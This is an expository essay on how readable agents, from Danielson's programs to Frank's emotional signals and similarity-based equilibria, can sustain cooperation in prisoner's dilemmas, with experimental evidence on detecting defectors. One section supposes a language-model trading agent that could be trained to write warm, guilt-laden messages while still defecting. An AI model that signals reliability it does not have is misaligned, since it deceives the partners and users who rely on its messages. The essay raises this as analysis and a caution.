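Philipps thought the argument showed that Danielson could not derive morality from rationality. He cited an example of Gauthier's in which a farmer kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. By the same reasoning, a state would get rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis had nobody to attack. Philipps still thought Danielson's model was worth taking seriously because, in his view, people really do argue this way in law and politics.

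Philipps's objection seems right. Danielson's argument shows that exploiting the naive can have a useful side effect, but not that the naive deserve to be exploited. Exploitation is also wasteful, because a reciprocal cooperator and its victim earn 3 between them, while two agents that swap their goods earn 4.

Philipps doubted that exploitation was generally the more rational policy. He cited Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered by offering goods at the lowest feasible price, which left buyers no reason to haggle. Bargaining takes time, and the four payoffs leave out the time a merchant loses by testing every customer's resolve.

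### Copying and the cost of inspection

Danielson's players did not all have to keep the principles they began with. The book goes beyond Gauthier in promoting the testing and copying of principles, as its publisher's summary puts it. A small calculation with the four players shows what copying can do. Suppose that each kind starts with a quarter of the population, and that its share then grows or shrinks in proportion to what it earns. The figures are percentages:

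| | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors | Conditional cooperators | Reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **After one round of copying** | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| **After two rounds** | 9 | 20 | 31 | 39 |

The unconditional cooperators decline fastest, and as they disappear, both the defectors and the reciprocal cooperators lose the players they exploit. Once no unconditional cooperators remain, reciprocal and conditional cooperators earn exactly the same, so copying no longer favours either over the other. Danielson returned to this kind of contest in *Competition among cooperators* (2002), which starts from the finding that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies can survive evolutionary pressure.

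Inspection may also lower a program's payoff, and Danielson devoted a chapter to the costs of information. Suppose that a program loses 0.1 each time it reads a partner. In a population of conditional cooperators, everyone earns 1.9. An unconditional cooperator, which doesn't read its partners, earns 2, so others have reason to copy it. As more do so, fewer agents check their partners, and defectors can spread.

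A population of reciprocal cooperators does not have this weakness. Everyone again earns 1.9, but an agent that ships without looking earns 0 and a defector earns 1. Gauthier objected to exploiting agents that ship without looking, but this exploitation makes careful reading worthwhile.

The reciprocal cooperator, though, must learn whether its partner would ship and also whether the partner would have shipped anyway. If learning the second fact lowers their payoff by another 0.05, reciprocal cooperators earn more than conditional ones only while unconditional cooperators make up more than 5 per cent of the population.

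### Programs that wait for each other

All these results depend on two programs being able to finish reading each other and reach a decision, which can be difficult. Suppose Alder and Birch both install a conditional cooperator that runs its partner's program to see what the partner will do. Alder's program runs Birch's, which runs Alder's again, and this repeats forever, so neither ever gives an order.

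Some pairs of rules would fail even if the programs did stop. If Alder's rule is to match Birch and Birch's rule is to do the opposite of Alder, no pair of orders satisfies both rules. If each one's rule is to match the other, two outcomes satisfy both rules, and the rules don't determine which will happen.

Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided the problem by arranging them in levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he began with the ordinary game, in which each side either ships or holds back. At the next level, one side can base its move on the other's. If that side is Birch, it has four possible rules: always ship, never ship, match Alder, or do the opposite of Alder. At the level after that, Alder can base its move on which of the four rules Birch has picked. No rule has to refer to another rule at its own level,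 so the rules are not circular.

One extra level is not enough for cooperation. If Alder ships, Birch does better by never shipping than by matching. With two extra levels, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Birch matches Alder, and Alder ships if Birch's rule is to match, but otherwise holds back. Both ship and earn 2. If Birch changes its rule, Alder holds back and Birch earns at most 1. If Alder holds back instead, Birch does too, and Alder earns 1.

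Alder's rule in this equilibrium amounts to reciprocal cooperation. Philipps shows how little separates it from Gauthier's rule by writing out how each treats Birch's four possible rules:

| Birch's rule | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | ships | holds back |
| Match Alder | ships | ships |
| Do the opposite of Alder | holds back | holds back |
| Never ship | holds back | holds back |

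There are 16 possible rules at this level and 65,536 at the next. Some of the higher-level rules respond to reciprocal cooperation itself, such as Philipps's example of a rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. This rule would punish the "monster", but an unconditional defector could exploit it every time, so Philipps thought it would need support from other rules to survive.

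Howard's hierarchy does not determine which side plays at which level, or explain why a player would carry out its conditional plan when the time came. Danielson's programs avoid the second problem because the program that Birch reads also gives Alder's order. But if both companies install the same program, Howard's levels no longer prevent the circle.

According to Philipps, this matters more for reciprocal cooperators than for conditional ones. If two conditional cooperators face each other, either can safely commit to shipping because the other will follow. A reciprocal cooperator can't safely go first, because its partner might treat the commitment as unconditional and keep the goods.

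Danielson's solution was to have a program examine its partner's text without running it. The program might, for example, look for a conditional disposition in the text (MacDonald 1996). It reads a fixed piece of code and stops, so it cannot get caught in a loop. Danielson used this method to build approximations of the conditional and the reciprocal cooperator that cooperate with copies of themselves.

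Danielson's programs are only approximations because they can't reach a decision with every possible partner. Reading a program's text also raises a problem that running it would not, since two programs can behave the same way but be written quite differently. Computer scientists later addressed these limits with formal proofs and simulations designed to stop.

Philipps suggested a simpler way to break deadlocks. If two players have the same rule and it doesn't settle what they should do, they should cooperate. He noted that Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version. Philipps's suggestion resolves the deadlock between two reciprocal cooperators, but it is an extra instruction that does not follow from reciprocal cooperation.

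### Chicken

Danielson also had his players compete in Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Philipps illustrates the game with an example from Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward. Two farmers live behind the same dike, and a storm is coming. If both reinforce the dike, each gets 2. If only one does the work, the dike still holds, but the worker gets 1 and the idle neighbour gets 3. If neither works, their land floods and both get 0.

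Chicken swaps the prisoner's dilemma payoffs for being exploited and for mutual defection, so defecting no longer dominates. You do better to work if your neighbour won't and to stay at home if he will. Philipps says that promises are the best way to win cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, while threats work best in Chicken.

Being readable therefore helps a different kind of agent in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional defector gets only 1 from partners that can read it. In Chicken, a partner that sees the defector will never work gets 1 if it repairs the dike and 0 if it doesn't, so it repairs the dike and the defector earns 3.

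Philipps describes a successful player called the bully, which is tough with soft partners and gives in to tough ones. Two bullies can't settle what to do, because each one's choice depends on whether the other is soft. A more sophisticated bully reads its partner's rule. It doesn't work for unconditional cooperators or simple bullies, works with partners that match its own choice, and gives in to unconditional defectors.

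This rule differs from reciprocal cooperation only in that the sophisticated bully cooperates with unconditional defectors, while the reciprocal cooperator defects against them. Each act gives the better result against an unconditional defector in that rule's own game. The same calculating approach produces a fairly decent trading partner in one game and a bully in the other, which lends some support to Gauthier's suspicion of it.

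Philipps suggested that a computer could breed the reciprocal cooperator from a conditional cooperator and a simple bully. In the order of the table above, the conditional cooperator's responses are ship, ship, hold, hold, and the bully's are hold, hold, ship, ship. Replacing the conditional cooperator's first response with the bully's gives hold, ship, hold, hold, which is the reciprocal cooperator. Philipps did not want to leave such breeding to competition alone, and thought people should judge the new rules by moral standards from outside the simulation.

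The publisher's summary says that Danielson's moral robots do better than amoral ones in games like the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Philipps was less hopeful about Chicken, where he found fewer kinds of behaviour that were both moral and rational. He suggested that lawmakers might have more reason to intervene in situations like Chicken.

### What a program cannot hide

Danielson's players inspect each other's decision procedures directly, so a program can't appear to have a different procedure from the one it uses. The philosopher Richmond Campbell had earlier proposed that agents look for an observable sign that goes along with a cooperative disposition. Holly Smith objected that an agent could display the sign and defect anyway, an objection that Danielson's design avoids.

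Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, asked how one agent could be sure that it was seeing the other's whole procedure, since an apparently transparent agent might be hiding a treacherous part. In his review, MacDonald replied that Danielson had only claimed that transparent agents, if there were any, could cooperate without looping. Danielson had built such agents, some of them just four lines of Prolog, in a world that made such deception impossible.

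This is a good defence of Danielson's claim, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who wants to use the result. Birch would need to confirm that the code it received from Alder was complete and that Alder was really running it. MacDonald himself thought that people can almost always find ways to hide their intentions.

Danielson's transparent programs also read each other without error, with an acceptance rate of 1 and a false acceptance rate of 0. Small errors are enough to change the results. A reciprocal cooperator that mistakenly ships to one in ten unconditional defectors earns an average of 0.9 from them, while a defector would earn 1. Whether Alder should install the reciprocal cooperator then depends on which program Birch chooses.

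## Frank's emotional signals and the experiments on detecting cooperators

Danielson's players had code that others could read. People don't, but the economist Robert Frank argued that their emotions can also reveal their dispositions, though less accurately. The guilt that stops someone from cheating may also show in that person's face, giving a prospective partner who notices it some evidence that the person will cooperate. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent and that a certain share of them keep their bargains, and Frank tried to explain both. Experimenters can test his account's prediction that strangers who talk for a while before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can tell, better than chance, who will cooperate.

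### The commitment problem

An essay in Prospect retells a story by the economist Thomas Schelling about a kidnapper who would let his victim go if he could be sure that she would keep quiet. She promises to, but once she is free she can break the promise without consequence, so he has no reason to believe her. Schelling's solution was for her to confess to a terrible crime of her own. Each could then give evidence against the other, so both would stay silent. The essay points out that few victims have committed a crime as serious as kidnapping that they could confess to.

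Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modeled problems like the kidnap victim's, in which people need to commit to something that will look unattractive when the time comes. Hume's farmers had this problem, and so does Birch if Alder must ship first. Frank's solution was a conscience. If the victim would feel terrible about breaking her word, and the kidnapper could see this, he could safely release her.

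Someone with a conscience, like the agent described earlier that gets a satisfaction worth 1.5 from shipping to like-minded partners, wants different things from a straightforward maximizer. Frank asked which tastes would help their owner get ahead, rather than taking them as fixed. In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), he describes a general rule that theorists may add tastes to the model of narrow self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those tastes do not hamper people in competing for resources. A hidden conscience fails this test for the same reason that reliability doesn't benefit an opaque agent, but a visible one can pass because it attracts partners. Frank's example in 1987 was the blush, which can expose a lie and cause great embarrassment, but a reputation for blushing is valuable where deals depend on trust. He developed the argument at length in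 *Passions within Reason* (1988).

### The price of a careful look

Frank's model has two types of people, who pair up for a joint venture structured as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The honest type never cheats a partner, even when nobody could punish the cheating, and the dishonest type always does. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes both types in the model as giving off clues to their emotions through posture, breathing, perspiration and the muscles of the face. Honest people can use these clues to recognize one another, but doing so takes time or effort.

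Suppose that a careful look lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.5 and always enables them to find another cooperator. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a cooperator who looks earns 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. A cooperator who takes the first available partner earns 2h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. These payoffs are equal when h is 0.75.

If more than 75 per cent of the population cooperates, looking isn't worth its cost. Defectors then meet cooperators who don't look, and earn 2h + 1, which is 1 more than the cooperators earn, so defectors multiply. If fewer than 75 per cent cooperate, looking is worth its cost, so cooperators pair off and earn 1.5. Defectors are left with each other and earn 1, so cooperators multiply. The population therefore moves back towards 75 per cent from either side. Doubling every figure, to payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0 and a cost of 1, doesn't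 change the result.

In this simple version, the two types never earn the same, because the defectors' payoff jumps from 1 to 2.5 when cooperators stop looking. The share of cooperators would therefore hover around 75 per cent instead of settling there.

The stable share of cooperators is 1 − c/2, where c is the cost of looking. The share is 95 per cent when c is 0.1 and 60 per cent when c is 0.8. If c is above 1, cooperators earn less than defectors whether they look or not, and they die out.

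Defectors survive whenever identifying them takes any effort, however small. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with each other and would disappear. Without the letter, cooperators have to make an effort to identify defectors, and they gain less from it as defectors become rarer. When 99 people in 100 are cooperators, a cooperator who doesn't check earns 1.98 on average. Checking would reduce that payoff by 0.5 to avoid an average loss of only 0.02, so cooperators don't check and the remaining defectors survive.

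Danielson's conditional cooperators had a similar weakness, since agents that skipped reading others saved effort and spread. In Frank's model, defectors then take advantage of this carelessness, which makes reading others worthwhile again.

Frank's cooperators do so well partly because those who look can find a better partner. If Alder could only accept or refuse a deal with Birch, spotting a cheat would get Alder 1 instead of 0, whereas a search would have got it 2. Looking would then earn 1 + h − c, where h is the share of cooperators and c is the cost of looking. With a cost of 0.5, looking earns more than careless shipping only if h is below 0.5, and more than defecting only if h is above 0.5, so cooperators cannot gain ground in any population. With a cost of 0.2, they gain ground when they make up between 20 and 80 per cent of the population, and dwindle below 20 per cent.

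### When the signals overlap

A perfectly reliable signal is also unrealistic, so Frank let the signal's strength vary among people of the same type. Some honest people hardly blush, and some cheats naturally look sheepish.

To see what this does to a reader, suppose that we could score everyone's visible signs of conscience. The scores of each type form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the honest average is one point higher than the dishonest average. A reader accepts anyone who scores above some cutoff. If half the population is honest, three possible cutoffs give these results:

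| Cutoff | Acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Honest share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 0.69 | 0.31 | 69% |
| At the honest average | 0.50 | 0.16 | 76% |
| One point above the honest average | 0.16 | 0.02 | 87% |

The signal is the same in all three rows. A stricter reader deals with fewer cheats but also turns away more honest people, rejecting five out of six of them at the highest cutoff. An honest person with a weak signal gains little from having a conscience, because they still won't cheat but attract few partners.

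### Cheats with an honest face

Frank's model resembles a well-known idea in biology. William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearer a visible feature, the ability to recognize that feature in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Richard Dawkins called the feature a green beard. Biologists doubt that such a gene could last, because a mutant that kept the beard but stopped helping would receive the same benefits without giving up anything to help others.

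Koliofotis shows that this objection applies to Frank's model. Two kinds of behaviour and two kinds of signal can combine in four ways, but the model includes only cooperators who look honest and defectors who look dishonest. It leaves out mimics (defectors who look honest), who would take over the population. According to Koliofotis, Frank's result depends on leaving them out, and Frank gave no reason for doing so.

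Koliofotis replies on Frank's behalf that evolution works on the emotion. If one emotion causes both the honest behaviour and the honest look, a mutation that removes the behaviour by removing the emotion also removes the look. He calls this a red-beard explanation, to distinguish it from one in which the genes for the beard and the behaviour are merely inherited together.

A shared cause for the signal and the cooperation seems a better explanation of why a signal is hard to fake than a fitness penalty for faking. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, note that if signalling merely carries a larger penalty for defectors, any mutation that lets them signal with as small a penalty as cooperators will spread. A shared cause involves no penalty that a mutation could reduce. But this explanation works only if nothing except the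 emotion produces the look. Most people can smile at someone they are about to cheat, while few can blush on purpose, so it suits blushes better than smiles. Koliofotis also grants that researchers have yet to establish which emotions go with which signs, since one emotion can have several expressions and several emotions can share the same expression.

Neither Gauthier's theory nor evolutionary theory settles whether detection or mimicry improves faster. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race that might end in a standoff or give one side an advantage.

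### Thirty minutes of conversation

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the classic experiment in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew that prisoner's dilemmas would follow, and they could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each person then played the game with each of the other two, for 3, 2, 1 or 0 dollars. They also predicted what each of the other two would do and rated their confidence in each prediction from 50 to 100. The experimenters did not reveal anyone's choices to the other players.

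The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance. A player who planned to defect had half an hour to persuade two people to cooperate. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) regard this design as a stronger test than most studies of first impressions, because the players could gain by deceiving each other.

If most people cooperate and most guesses are "cooperate", guesses made without any insight will be right more than half the time. In one of Sparks and colleagues' own studies, participants who already knew each other predicted correctly 70 per cent of the time, but chance would have produced 74.5 per cent, given how often participants cooperated and how often they guessed "cooperate".

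For this reason, Sparks and colleagues compared studies by their odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a player predicting cooperation were twice as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for those who went on to defect. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions were unrelated to what the partners did. The team ran three new studies and reanalysed the data from an experiment by Jeannette Brosig (2002), in which participants talked in pairs for ten minutes. They then combined these four studies with the 1993 experiment and a study by Reed and colleagues (2012).

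| Study | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
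| All six studies combined | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

People read each other better than chance, although results varied considerably between studies. The study that found no effect used the largest groups, which fits Frank's suggestion that people reveal less when a conversation is spread across more participants. Study 3 has the highest ratio, but its players knew that their partners would learn what they had done. Concern for reputation could therefore have influenced their choices, so study 3 is the least like a true one-shot game. Leaving it out lowers the combined ratio to 1.99.

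The researchers also excluded players who had openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them. Including these players would have raised the accuracy without testing whether people can detect defectors who hide their intentions.

An odds ratio does not give the acceptance rate or the false acceptance rate, but if we know one, we can calculate the other. If readers accept 80 per cent of cooperators, a ratio of 2.19 means that they also accept about 65 per cent of defectors, with a range of 53 to 75 per cent across the confidence interval. Players in these studies tended to predict too much cooperation, so a high false acceptance rate is realistic. These results suggest that people are translucent, but much closer to opaque than to transparent.

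### Small talk before a surprise game

Announcing the game gives cheats a reason to pretend and lets players ask each other directly what they will do. Manson and colleagues argue that this changes the task from detecting defectors to detecting liars. Like a lie detector, a player who judges whether a promise is sincere is testing an intention rather than a disposition.

Manson and colleagues therefore didn't tell their participants before the conversation that they would play a game. They put 105 students into groups of three strangers of the same sex and filmed them chatting for ten minutes. Each student then played a prisoner's dilemma by computer with each of the other two, for 9, 6, 3 or 0 dollars, three times the usual payoffs. Afterwards the students guessed how their partners had played and earned a dollar for each correct guess.

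The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their decisions. They guessed their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, against 108.1 expected by chance. Among people who watched the films, those who learned of the game only afterwards guessed correctly 228 times out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance. Different judges also did not agree about who looked cooperative.

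More than 90 per cent of the students made the same choice towards both partners, as we would expect if they had a stable tendency that partners could detect. But the partners seem to have guessed from their own choices instead, since 87 per cent of guesses matched the guesser's own move. After allowing for this, students were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation. These people were more inclined to defect on partners who had interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. Manson and colleagues connect the expectation of cooperation with the charm that psychopaths can display, which would make such people natural mimics.

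The length of the conversation can't explain the difference from the earlier results, since Brosig's participants also had ten minutes. But they talked in pairs and knew they would play a game afterward. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people who meet with no game in mind may form accurate impressions of things other than how someone will play. The evidence on surprise games is mixed, though. David DeSteno and colleagues (2012) found that strangers who talked face to face before a surprise game predicted each other's choices more accurately than strangers who talked by web chat.

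DeSteno's team also looked for the specific signs and found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands and face gave less to their partners. Manson and colleagues coded the same four behaviours in their own films and found no connection with defecting. Reed and colleagues studied facial expressions and found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than players who showed contempt. The smile accompanied a promise, so this result may again be about sincerity.

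Sparks and colleagues found tentative evidence that the guesser matters more than the signal. In most of the data they analysed, grouping predictions by guesser fitted better than grouping them by player. They took this to suggest that noticing signs of an intention to cheat may matter more than showing signs of good faith. If so, Frank's theory may wrongly emphasise the person sending the signal. In his theory, a conscience benefits its owner because other people can detect it, but if they mainly detect cheats who look guilty, honest people have no special way to stand out.

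### Better than chance and still losing

Frank's theory requires people to read each other accurately enough to make honesty profitable. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) distinguished this from doing better than chance. They accepted that people who can make promises face to face predict each other's choices better than chance, but in their analysis selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, so evolution would favour the selfish.

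The combined odds ratio shows how this can happen. Suppose that cooperators ship to 80 per cent of other cooperators and to 65 per cent of defectors. Two cooperators who meet each earn 1.8 on average. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 in 65 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2.3. Cooperators also earn less than defectors when the two meet, so defectors do better whatever the mix of the population. As with Gauthier's inequality, readers would have to accept cooperators more than twice as often as defectors before cooperators could earn more.

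In these experiments, however, the players could not choose their partners, while Frank's cooperators search for one another. Choice helps only a little if players read each other this poorly. In a population that is half cooperators, cooperators would make up 55 per cent of the people accepted by readers with these rates. A cooperator who ships to an accepted partner would earn about 1.1 on average, even if no honest partner ever refused, against 1 for picking partners blindly. Cooperators should therefore pay at most 0.1 to read a partner before choosing. The earlier example, in which they gladly paid 0.5, assumed that they never made a mistake.

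These figures are evidence against Frank's mechanism in brief meetings between strangers. They are weaker evidence about people who have known each other for years. Brosig's few acquainted pairs predicted each other perfectly, but acquaintances in the first of Sparks and colleagues' studies did no better than chance. Acquaintances also know something of each other's past conduct and may meet again, so they have reasons besides emotional signals to trust each other.

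### Expressed feeling in a language model

Suppose Alder's purchasing agent is a language model, and it tells Birch that it would feel awful about letting a partner down. Whether the model feels anything does not settle how much weight Birch should give the message. On Koliofotis's account, a blush is informative because the emotion behind it also governs what the person does. The agent's message would be informative in the same way only if whatever produced it also governed the agent's later order to the warehouse.

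The wording of an agent's message doesn't guarantee how it will act. A model that will ship the cable can write a sentence about guilt as easily as one that will hold it back, and Alder can get that sentence by asking for it in the instructions. A developer can deliberately produce a defector that looks honest by training the agent's tone but not its conduct, whereas evolution depends on a chance mutation to produce one.

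Warmth and reliability might still be correlated for a time. If training a model to keep bargains also made its messages warmer, warm messages would be some evidence of reliability, which is all translucency requires. But the evidence would weaken as soon as developers noticed that warmth wins deals. Birch could not tell from the messages alone whether the correlation still held, because reliable and unreliable agents would by then be writing the same thing.

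People may respond to such signs anyway. In a second experiment, DeSteno and colleagues had a humanoid robot perform the four gestures that they had linked to ungenerous play. Participants who saw these gestures while talking with the robot expected it to give them less than participants who saw other gestures did. The robot's operators controlled its movements, so its gestures lacked whatever link gestures have to intention in people, but participants interpreted them as if that link existed. Predicting what a language model will do requires evidence that is harder for its developer to change than the model's messages.

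## Models in which others see a player's strategy imperfectly

Gauthier's p and q measure how often agents recognize each other, but don't specify what evidence they use. In later theorists' models, a partner may notice a change of plan, receive a rough measure of how alike the two players are, or sometimes see what the other player wants. Each kind of evidence can support cooperation when the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, but only under particular assumptions about errors.

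### A change of plan that may show

Game theorists usually assume that if one player switched to a different act, everyone else would still act the same. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass dropped this assumption. In their framework, each possible state of the world specifies what every player does, and a rule picks out the state that would hold if one player switched, in which the others may act differently. Halpern and Pass call players translucent if others may detect such a switch and respond to it.

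Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Their player intends to cooperate and thinks that its partner will cooperate with probability β. It also thinks that if it switches to defecting, the partner will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. (Here b is an amount, not the probability it stood for earlier.)

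The derivation, which Capraro and Halpern give in the full version of *Translucent Players* (2018), takes three lines. A player who cooperates pays c for certain and receives b with probability β, so it expects

βb − c.

A player who switches pays nothing, but the partner now cooperates only if it was going to and also fails to notice. The player then expects

(1 − α)βb.

Cooperating is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

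αβb ≥ c.

The left side is what the player expects to lose by being caught. The right side is what it saves by defecting.

Alder's cable is worth 1 to Alder and 2 to Birch, so c is 1 and b is 2, and the condition becomes αβ ≥ 0.5:

| Chance that Birch ships (β) | α must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

If β is below 0.5, Alder should hold back even if Birch is certain to notice. With β at 0.9 and α at 0.8, Alder expects 1.80 from shipping and 1.36 from holding back. At comparable odds, Gauthier's straightforward maximizers also earned 1.36. His constrained maximizers earned only 1.70 because they sometimes failed to recognize each other, whereas players in Capraro and Halpern's model never mistake an honest player for a cheat.

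### Believing that others can see

Capraro and Halpern stress that the derivation depends only on the player's beliefs, not on whether Birch would really notice. They wanted to explain why people cooperate in experiments where anonymous strangers play by computer and have no faces to read. They suggest that people get used to being partly readable in everyday life and still believe they are readable in the laboratory, where this is arguably wrong.

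Some evidence supports this. Capraro and Halpern cite a finding by Thomas Gilovich and others that liars overestimate how easily people detect their lies. They also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous and less likely to litter. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma they discuss, 63 per cent of players defected when they did not know the other player's choice, but 90 per cent did when they knew it. If the other player has already chosen, a change of plan can no longer affect that choice, so the model predicts more defection. However, someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the other's would behave the same way.

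The model therefore explains why people might cooperate, but it does not show that cooperating leaves them better off. Suppose that β is 0.9 and Birch cannot notice anything. Alder ships because it fears being caught, and earns 1.8 when it could have earned 2.8. A player who always cooperates will also never discover that its α was too high. The full version defines a translucent equilibrium, in which players must be right about how often others cooperate but may be wrong about how others would respond if a player switched.

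The same reasoning extends to larger games. In a public goods game, N players each have a dollar and decide how much of it to put in a common pool. Every dollar in the pool pays ρ to each player, where ρ is less than 1, so keeping a dollar saves its owner 1 − ρ. It also leads an expected αβ(N − 1) other players to keep theirs, and each of those dollars would have paid ρ. Contributing is worthwhile when

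αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, αβ has to reach 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.1 in a group of eleven. Experimenters do find that people contribute more when the group is larger or the return is higher. But the calculation assumes that each additional person is as likely as the others to notice a change of plan. This seems doubtful, since the study with the largest groups in Sparks and colleagues' meta-analysis found no ability to detect defectors.

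In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a sum between L and H. If the sums differ, the airline pays both owners the lower one, plus a bonus for the owner who named it and minus the same amount for the other. Both would do well by naming H, but each gains by naming a slightly lower sum, and in equilibrium both name L. When α is at least one half, a translucent player names H if the bonus is at most (H − L)β/(1 − αβ). With sums from 2 to 100 and both beliefs, α and β, at 0.5, the bonus can be as high as 65. Real players also cooperate less as the bonus grows.

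Larger groups have the opposite effect in Bertrand competition, where several firms each set a price and the firm with the lowest price makes the sale. A firm gains from keeping its price high only if every rival does the same. The model rules out cooperation whenever β, raised to the power of the number of rivals, is below the ratio of the lowest allowed price to the highest. If that ratio is 0.2 and β is 0.8, cooperation is impossible with nine or more firms, however visible they think they are. In experiments, too, players keep prices high less often when there are more firms or the price floor is higher.

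The model correctly predicts the direction of all these effects, provided that enough people hold each combination of beliefs. Several rival theories do not. One implies that at most half of players will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but nearly 80 per cent cooperated when the benefit was ten times the cost. However, a theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also predicts these effects correctly. Nobody had measured α, so the fit is only modest evidence that people cooperate because they believe they are readable. Capraro and Halpern do not claim that this belief is the only cause.

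### A number for how alike two players are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two companies each submit a policy, which is a rule for choosing an act. Each policy receives a single noisy number measuring how different the two policies are, and chooses its act based on that number. This requires far less than full access to the other side's code.

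Under the simplest useful policy, a company ships if its number is at or below some threshold and otherwise holds back. Each company's number is the gap between the two companies' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each company. Suppose the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both companies set a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always ship.

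If Alder lowers its threshold, it becomes stricter and also widens the gap, so it ships less often for two reasons. Birch sees the wider gap and ships less often too. The table shows the result when Birch keeps its threshold at 1:

| Alder's threshold | Alder ships | Birch ships | Alder earns | Birch earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
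| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Alder can't gain by lowering its threshold, so mutual shipping is an equilibrium. It is fragile with these payoffs, because Alder loses nothing by lowering its threshold to 0.5, while Birch's payoff falls from 2 to 0.5. If each batch were worth three times as much to the other company, Alder would get 3, 2.75 and 2.5 in the first three rows, and would have a reason to keep its threshold at 1.

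The two companies also have to settle on the same threshold. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, including those at which they rarely ship. It is also an equilibrium for neither company ever to ship.

If the noise doubles, the companies can double their thresholds and behave as before, so more noise does not necessarily make cooperation harder. The shape of the noise matters more. Noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit, so a policy with any finite threshold will sometimes reject an exact copy of itself. With this noise and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best equilibrium has both thresholds at the peak of the curve, and each company ships half the time and earns 1.5.

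Manipulation is a more serious problem. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a variant in which a player can sometimes force the reading to zero, so that it looks like an exact copy. Suppose a policy that never ships succeeds in this with probability m against a partner that would otherwise reject it. It earns 3 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, an average of 1 + 2m, so it does better than an honest policy, which earns 2, when m is greater than one half.

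The outcome also depends heavily on who defines "alike". Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. This includes lopsided outcomes, such as Alder always shipping while Birch ships two times in three, which gives Alder 1.33 and Birch 2.33. They also show that in games like this one, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them symmetrically, no policy looks more like another policy than a copy of it would, and players learn little from a high reading. Without these conditions, a company that designs the measure could make the deal favour itself.

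### Can learning agents find the cooperative policy?

To find out, the same team trained neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Each network had to produce a mathematical function, and the closer that function was to a particular target, the more the network cooperated. Each network scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Two networks took turns updating to score higher against each other, and each received a noisy measure of how different they were.

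In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network benefits from shipping only to similar partners if its partner has the same policy, but defecting is best if the partner ignores similarity. Random starts rarely lead to cooperation because two networks are very unlikely to find that policy by chance at the same time.

The team then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, which taught it to cooperate with copies and defect against strangers. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but less once they started adjusting to each other. In 26 of 28 runs, they settled into partial cooperation. Their average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

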